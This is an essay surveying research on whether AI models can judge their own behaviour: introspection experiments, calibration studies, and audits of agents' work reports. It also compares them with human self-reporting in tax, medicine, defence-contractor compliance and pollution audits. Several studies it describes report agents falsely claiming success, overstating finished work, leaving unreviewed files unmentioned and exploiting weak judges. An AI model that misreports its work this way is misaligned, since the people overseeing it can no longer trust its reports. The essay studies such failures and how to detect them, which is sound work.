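Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report evidence that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour. They asked models to predict, for example, the fifth word of their own response, or which option they would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it at length. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across these and two other tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). In the moral dilemmas, GPT 5.2's prediction of its reasoned choice was also closer to that choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma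 was, so it wasn't merely reporting its first reaction.

Naphade and colleagues asked about a single response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference matters. When a model reads a prompt, it begins the same computation that would produce its response, and a prediction can draw on that computation. But no single computation can show how often a model abandons correct answers, just as no single inspection can show how often a worker follows the rules.

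Some of their preliminary data fit this explanation. When they showed models the exact exam questions and asked how another named model would score, the predictions matched the predicting model's own results (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Models apparently started solving a question when they read it, and the outcome affected their prediction regardless of which model it was about. If so, a model can have privileged access to its next answer and use that information without being able to identify it as being about itself.

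### Concept injection

Testing predictions can't show whether a model detects anything about its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed that state directly. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude models as they read a request to tell him about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented "dust".

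In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, he added one of these patterns to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for the concept, and then named the concept correctly. If it had written the word first, it could have worked out the concept by reading its own answer.

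Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported an injected thought. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, and found that they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies with swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations earlier in the conversation, it said it had meant to write the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly. They seem to have checked the word against something in their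 earlier activations, a kind of check that many participants in the photograph studies did not appear to make.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, that injection is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use, and that models often added details he couldn't verify. One model described an injected thought as "overly intense", a detail it may have invented. Even when a model correctly reports an injected thought, the rest of its account may be no better grounded than the reasons people gave for choosing stockings.

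### Input cues and unusual prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access to its own states, and its report must come from a second-order computation, in which one part of the network represents the state of another. A smoke alarm fails the second condition because it responds to smoke without representing itself as having detected any.

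Singh and colleagues began with an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that seemed to show that models have privileged access to their own activations. Ji-An's team had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Success appeared to require knowledge of those activations, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only the words. They also trained the measure used to sort the sentences on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models then did little better than they would have by always choosing the larger group.

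Lindsey's experiment can't fail in this way, because nothing in the text reveals the injected concept. Singh and colleagues objected that it included only normal and injected trials, so a model that could tell something was odd, but not what, would answer correctly on both. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations.

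Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when their only options were to report an injected thought or nothing unusual. But they also reported injected thoughts on many gaslight trials. In another version, they could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed close to chance, mostly choosing the injected thought, while Qwen tended to choose no manipulation. Their earlier success could therefore have come from sensitivity to anything unusual.

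Both sets of results can be sound because they answer different questions. Lindsey showed that a model's report can depend on an internal change that no reader of the conversation could see. Singh and colleagues showed that such a report needn't mean the model can tell an internal change from a strange prompt, so the report alone doesn't establish that an internal change occurred.

The objection applies less directly to Claude than to the models that Singh and colleagues tested. Claude also had to name the injected concept, which it couldn't have done just by sensing that something was odd. But once it had noticed something, the injected pattern might have pushed it towards the right word. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. They could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly, so they weren't just mistaking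 the injection for text. Lindsey didn't ask them to distinguish an injection from a manipulative prompt. Outsiders can't run that test on the same models because only Anthropic has access to the activations.

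## How AI systems judge their own finished work

General self-descriptions, such as those Blandfort and Pawar collected, are hard to check because they cover many situations. A report about one finished task is easier to check, since anyone can run a program to see whether a model has repaired it. Such reports matter most for AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools to edit files, run commands or look up records. The person who assigned the task often reads only the agent's final report.

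### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can state its judgement as a probability. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it succeeds. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks. If it completes 40 of them, it is calibrated. If it completes only 15, its success rate is 30%, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

A calibrated agent's estimates may still not help anyone decide which work to check. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks and always estimates a 30% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks it failed. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation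 gives 1.

### Predicting success before and during the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at these predictions. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so more capable models aren't reliably better at judging their own abilities.

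A second experiment penalised overconfidence. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each task it solved and lost $1 for each one it failed. It could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Sonnet profited mainly by becoming more cautious, since it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities reflected the estimates they acted on.

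Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 longer tasks and asked for a new estimate after each tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The first two experiments switched this reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result. Those experiments may therefore understate how well reasoning models can judge a task in ordinary use.

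### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model, with no memory of doing the work, judged each attempt. It could read the files but couldn't run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
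|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate three-quarters of the way through | 12 points | 45 points | −10 points |
| Overestimate after an ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |

Gemini was the most overconfident. After reviewing the finished work, it predicted a 77% success rate on average, but the actual rate was 22%. Before the work began, it had predicted 99%.

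The models' estimates fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop isn't good evidence of growing self-knowledge. Reviewing the finished work didn't help much either. AUROC ranged from .51 to .58 after an ordinary review, compared with .53 to .64 before the work began. It was lower after the review for all three models, but the differences are too small to be sure that seeing the solution made their judgements worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer.

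In one of their examples, a reviewer gave a sensible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct, but the change failed. A reviewer told to look for problems gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three, but apparently for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so the instruction only made its estimates more pessimistic. Statistically adjusting its ordinary estimates using known outcomes gave much better calibration. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), as they would if the models were finding real faults, but there were too few successes for either difference to be statistically clear.

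Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, since GPT solved more tasks overall.

Asking several models is a weak safeguard if they make the same mistake. Before the work began, the three models agreed about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

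### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. The AI agent falsely claimed success in 36% of the failures. In another 44%, it admitted that it couldn't do the task, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The rest were ambiguous. The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to justify the claim in its written reasoning without checking it.

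False success made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system independently. That fits the finding that people who cheated were far more likely to admit it when a record could exist. But telecom was the only area with such a check, and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

The study's most striking figure, 75.8%, comes from a second set of tests, in which agents handled email, payments and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, and Advani compared this status with the result of an automatic test. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status, 1,425 were recorded as successes. The figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani left out two other designs because they always recorded success when they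 finished, and also excluded runs that stopped without recording anything.

False successes made up about 41% of the two designs' 3,510 attempts, so the 75.8% doesn't mean that agents falsely claim success on three-quarters of their tasks. An auditor who has only the agent's report needs to know how often "success" is false. About 71% of these designs' 2,014 success reports were false, while all 454 of their failure reports were true. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old when the study appeared, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current agents.

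Companies often use another language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations, and none exceeded an AUROC of .65 at separating false successes from real ones, even with a full specification of the agent's task. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score from .58 to .64. In the second set of tests, which had no closing messages, the judges apparently took long series of actions as a sign of success, and the best reached only .54.

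A simple statistical classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of the customer-service conversations caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

### Checking reports against the agent's records

Newer judges can do better when they compare each claim with a record of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real programming sessions. One researcher checked 435 reports against the conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or didn't support. About a fifth of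 individual claims were unfaithful, judging by the accuracy figures in the paper.

The researchers then asked GPT-6 Astra to find the unfaithful claims, and with a simple request it found 60% of them. When it was told to check each claim against the records, using a catalogue of common errors, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani's judges also saw the agents' actions, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

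To build the catalogue, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had run the tests, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which the test results alone would not have shown. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents errors that are hard for users to see.

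Admissions of failure were again more trustworthy than claims of success in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a file without having run that version.

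### Confession training

If agents often leave failures unreported but seldom report failures that didn't happen, developers could reward them for admitting failure. OpenAI described such a method in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks it for a report called a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and mentions any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can gain by admitting that it cheated.

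In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the length requirement.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reported that the average chance of a false negative was 4.4%. This is the chance that the model both breaks an instruction and doesn't confess, out of all its answers. It isn't the share of violations that go unconfessed, which is:

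share unconfessed = chance of violating and not confessing / chance of violating

In 1,000 answers, 4.4% is 44 unconfessed violations, which the model either hid or missed. That is about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in 500 of the answers, but 44% if it broke them in only 100.

| Illustrative violation rate | Share of violations unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
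| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 88% |

OpenAI designed its tests to provoke violations, so they may have produced many. If they did, the model confessed to most of them. But the 4.4% figure, the share of all responses with an unconfessed violation, doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the violation rate is different. It would also fall if the model misbehaved less without becoming more candid. A model that confessed to everything would score 0%, so an auditor also needs the rate of false confessions.

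OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. If that is right, the training removed much of the deliberate misreporting and left the errors the model was unaware of, which rewarding candour can't correct. The training also didn't require anyone to know whether the model had followed its instructions. OpenAI argues that a truthful account is usually easier to support with evidence than an invented one. That seems plausible for wrong word counts, but a scoring model that overlooks the same mistake as the confessing model would reward a sincere but false report.

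In one experiment on whether a model could learn to fool the scorer, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which appeared to improve while getting worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all of its violations. This is encouraging, though OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Like other companies' assessments of their own models, the result needs independent confirmation.

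### Independent evidence and newer models

The closest independent work, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, rewarding answers that matched what the model did. The tests covered flattery, cheating on programming tasks and false claims to have run code.

| Method | Average AUROC for detecting misbehaviour |
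|---|---|
| Asking the untrained assistant afterwards | .776 |
| Another model reading the transcript | .828 |
| General honesty training | .864 |
| The same self-report training without a separate role | .877 |
| Separate observer role | .907 |

These results support giving self-reports their own channel, but they don't test OpenAI's method. The scores also came from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. When the observer instead reasoned and stated a probability, as it might for an auditor, its AUROC was .823, about the same as an untrained outside model's .828. Two larger models trained on the same material to describe Qwen scored below .70, which suggests that the observer had access to something they lacked. But the larger models may just have been poor at the task, since the untrained model outscored them too.

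Models may also become less candid when developers continue training them for other purposes. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' disclosure of their failures was unstable under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The study was controlled and didn't measure how common the problem is in real use.

Models may also report faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B reported having four traits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's reports could be true, because models can invent citations without special training. The questions were about traits rather than finished tasks, so these results don't contradict the finding that agents' reports of failure were reliable.

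Models from 2026 still often fail to disclose unfinished work when nobody asks about it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and say what they had covered. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

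The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the Luna version of GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure honestly. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. OpenAI's earlier work therefore hadn't solved the problem in the models' normal reports. This doesn't show that confession training fails, because the models gave only those normal reports.

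The rates may be lower on other work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mostly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model. But the false claims hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that some files still needed checking.

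## What happens when self-assessments are checked

A coding agent's report is easy to compare with the files the agent changed. What people and companies report about themselves is harder to check, but tax offices, researchers and regulators have sometimes done so using employers' records, exams, stopwatches and pollution meters.

### Danish tax returns

A tax return is a self-report with money at stake. In Denmark the tax authority already knows about some income, because employers report wages and banks report interest. It learns about other income, such as most earnings from self-employment, only if the taxpayer declares it. In 2011 Henrik Kleven and colleagues published an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

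Audits of Danish taxpayers found almost no evasion on income that third parties such as employers and banks had reported, but people had left out roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so the overall evasion rate was modest. The reporting system accounts for much of this, though someone who saw only the overall rate might attribute it to Danish honesty.

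The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter threatening an audit. They declared more of the income that nobody else reported, and the same amount of the income that third parties reported. Some people must therefore have known about income they would otherwise have left out, which is shading in the error model. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because some taxpayers may have misunderstood the rules. Auditors also probably missed cash payments that left no trace, so the true gap could be larger than the one they found.

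### Doctors and programmers

Doctors who rate their own competence usually have less to gain from a false answer. A 2006 review in *JAMA* by David Davis and colleagues found 17 studies of adequate quality that compared doctors' self-ratings with outside measures, such as exams, simulated patients and checks of medical records. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship between the self-ratings and the outside measure, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship.

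Doctors often choose their own further training, so a doctor who can't see a weakness won't sign up for the course that would correct it. But a count of studies gives a small study as much weight as a large one. It also doesn't measure overrating, and neither do the correlations for self-rated ability. Several of the studies also found the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the least skilled doctors rated themselves least accurately.

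In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

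The sample was small and the tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. It is more useful as evidence about self-assessment. The programmers had no obvious reason to lie, and each had just done the work. But a programmer who had done a task with AI could not then do it for the first time without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken.

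### Self-reports that held up

People report some facts about themselves quite accurately. In 2005, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies that compared students' self-reported grades with school records and found a correlation of about .90 for college grade averages. Students with low grades were less accurate, like the alumni who denied their poor grades to an interviewer.

Self-reports of smoking are also fairly accurate. In 1994 Donald Patrick and colleagues pooled studies that checked these reports against chemical traces in blood, saliva or breath. About 87% of people who tested positive for smoking had said they smoked, and about 89% of those who tested negative had said they didn't. Answers were less accurate in trials of treatments, where saying you smoked can mean admitting failure.

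In both cases people answered a question about a plain fact they almost certainly knew. A question such as "How good a doctor are you?" leaves much more room for error. Companies' statements that they comply with a rule fall in between, because the rule may be precise but the evidence is spread across many departments.

### American defence contractors

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the department has required companies that hold it to meet 110 security requirements since 2016, such as limiting who can log in. For years the department largely took the companies' word that they complied.

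The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether some contractors had adequate security controls. According to GAO's summary, companies did not implement the requirements consistently.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) then gave contractors a common way to score themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for most requirements it fails to meet, depending on how much damage the failure could do. For example, it loses five points for not controlling the use of removable drives and one for letting people reuse old user names too soon. A company with many serious failures can score well below zero.

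The method has three levels of assessment, which use the same scale.

| Level | Who assesses | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | The company's own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Department staff | Whether the plan describes a proper way to meet each requirement | Medium |
| High | Department staff | Evidence that the company does what the plan describes, such as scan results and demonstrations | High |

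The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) gives every basic assessment the lowest rating, "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". The rating does not depend on how careful the company was, so a score rated "Low" may still be correct.

An honest manager could easily give their company too high a score. Suppose a company has to set up two-factor authentication for all its staff and has done so for 75% of them. The method counts the requirement as unmet, even if the company has a plan to finish, but a manager who regards the work as practically done may count it as met. Other rules leave more room for judgement. For example, a software update may invalidate the certification of a company's encryption. The requirement can still count as met if this is a "temporary deficiency" that the company is properly correcting, so a manager who wants a good score has a reason to see deficiencies as temporary.

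### How far the contractors' scores were wrong

A high assessment begins with the contractor's own basic assessment, so the department's staff see both scores for the same company. The average difference between the two scores would directly measure overstatement among the companies assessed. The public figures measure it less directly. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which carries out assessments for the department, said that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years were compliant. This second-hand account of a spoken remark suggests that most of those companies fell short, but it does not show how many had claimed to be compliant. The agency may also have picked companies it had reason to worry about.

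A May 2026 survey of 302 contractors offers weaker evidence. CyberSheath, which paid for it, sells compliance services and so benefits if contractors doubt their own scores. The average score contractors reported was +51, up from +33 a year earlier and −12 in 2024 (MeriTalk, 2026). Over the same two years, the share of those with a score who were very or extremely confident in its accuracy fell from 94% to 65%. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) covers this drop.

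The survey doesn't fully support the headline. Contractors may have become less confident because they had learned what an assessor would ask for, in which case the newer scores could be more accurate. The survey didn't check scores against the companies' computers. The scores also weren't all flattering, since an average of +51 means contractors reported many unmet requirements. Among contractors who had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt. Companies that pay for an assessment presumably expect to pass, so over a third of these may have misjudged their readiness, even though nearly all had hired advisers to prepare.

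### The 2024 rule and its suspension

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to verify what contractors claimed. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of its suppliers, objected to the cost. The department simplified the programme and finalised the rule in October 2024. GAO describes its three levels:

- Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
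- Companies with controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements. If the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm has to assess them every three years. Otherwise they may assess themselves.
- Companies with the most critical information must meet 24 further requirements, and government staff assess them.

The rule therefore replaced self-assessment only where the information was more sensitive. Even companies that passed an outside assessment had to affirm their compliance each year. The first phase, which relied on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to start a year later.

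On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) states that the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force would review the programme within 60 days. In the meantime the department would rely on self-assessments and some government-led assessments, and companies still had to protect the information. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026) explains that programme offices may not require certification by an outside firm or the government's own third-level certification, and must remove such requirements from existing solicitations.

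Small contractors have reason to complain about the cost of outside assessments, but much of the expense comes from the security work. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a company with five employees was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an outside assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults. MeriTalk also quotes Small Business Administration figures that put the cost of certification for a small business at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If those figures are comparable, removing the outside assessor saves about a third. A company that intends to comply still has to pay the rest, while one that only claims to comply can save much more. Another speaker at the event that PubKGroup describes said that self-attestation can put contractors who pay for real security at a disadvantage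 to those who just say they have it.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors know what compliance costs them, so their responses are good evidence of the burden, but not of whether their scores are accurate. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, told the department that self-attestation had been tried and had failed, but it has an interest too, since its role exists because of the outside assessments.

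Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. The pause was still in place when contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. One told lawmakers that the task force saw the most promise in marking sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would need expensive protection. A 2026 revision of the procurement rules also dropped the older requirement for a basic assessment, according to the consultancy Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self-Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes*. Contractors now assess themselves through CMMC instead, and the government can still conduct medium and high assessments.

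A company that misreports its security also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government accused them of lacking required security plans for long periods between 2018 and 2024 and of submitting inaccurate assessments. The companies settled, so these remain allegations rather than court findings. The Act covers recklessness as well as deliberate lies, so the threat of a lawsuit may push managers to check more carefully before they sign.

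### Who checks the outside assessors

Outside assessment would also have had weaknesses. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented how it would cope if there were too few private assessors. Earlier, the DoD Office of Inspector General had found that the department had no process for verifying that The Cyber AB authorised only assessors who met all the requirements. Contractors would have paid the firms that assessed them, so a firm that failed many clients might have lost business to firms that failed fewer.

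### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the factory does neither.

The old system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The market price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them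 all. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring and a modest profit.
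- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning the factory.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To learn how accurate ordinary audits were, the agencies also made surprise visits to a random sample of the other factories. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. For particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true share was 59%. Pollution varies from day to day, which accounts for some disagreement between two visits. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and it wouldn't explain why so many false readings were just below the limit, where they show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

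Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. Firms that audited factories under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the difference can't be explained by the reform attracting more honest auditors. The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

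Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that the bonus for accuracy itself helped, but it didn't come from random assignment. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The same reform might work less well when an outside assessor gives an opinion on whether a company "limits access to authorised users", because that opinion is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, which can be taken again with a meter a week later.

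### Auditors who believe their own reports

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, that most bad audits result from unconscious bias rather than deliberate cheating. In their account, an accountant who depends on a client comes to see the client's side, and accounting rules are vague enough for her to reach a favourable conclusion in good faith. When she then searches her thoughts for bias, she finds none, as with the bias blind spot.

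In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company under review, and the other half that they had been hired by a company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the company under review were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounting followed the rules. They had no real client or fee at stake, so even an imaginary relationship seems to affect judgement. The experiment can't show how much bias years of real fees would add. Real audits also involve colleagues, reviewers and the risk of lawsuits, which could reduce bias.

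If the bias is unconscious, threatening auditors with punishment won't remove it, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore therefore wanted to change the relationship, for example by giving auditors fixed contracts during which the client couldn't dismiss them. An experiment in Gujarat partly supports their view. Duflo and colleagues present their reform there as a test of whether better incentives can overcome an auditor's ties to a client, and reporting did improve greatly. But the reform also loosened those ties, since the factory no longer chose or paid the auditor. Both accounts predict the improvement, but they differ on what would happen if the regulator added surprise checks and left the factories to hire their own auditors, which Duflo and colleagues didn't test.

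### AI developers

AI companies test their own models and publish the results, with sales, investment and regulation at stake. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions written for the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

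OpenAI's figure may have been accurate, since it had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems. But a customer who relied on the announcement would have expected a much better model than the one on sale. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath. Funding from the audited party doesn't always lead to a favorable result, particularly when anyone with access to the model can run a similar test.

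Other measurements are harder for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's own research its AI models do, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't see most of the work being rated. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a company might gain from looking either advanced or cautious. The trend would still be readable if the bias were constant, but that requires the same model, with the same instructions, to rate every period. If a newer model rates the later periods, differences in how it rates could be mistaken for changes in the work. Outside researchers could test for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without knowing when Anthropic did them or how its models had scored them.

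Rival companies can also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A competitor has no reason to be lenient unless it expects to be tested in return, but it may be too harsh.

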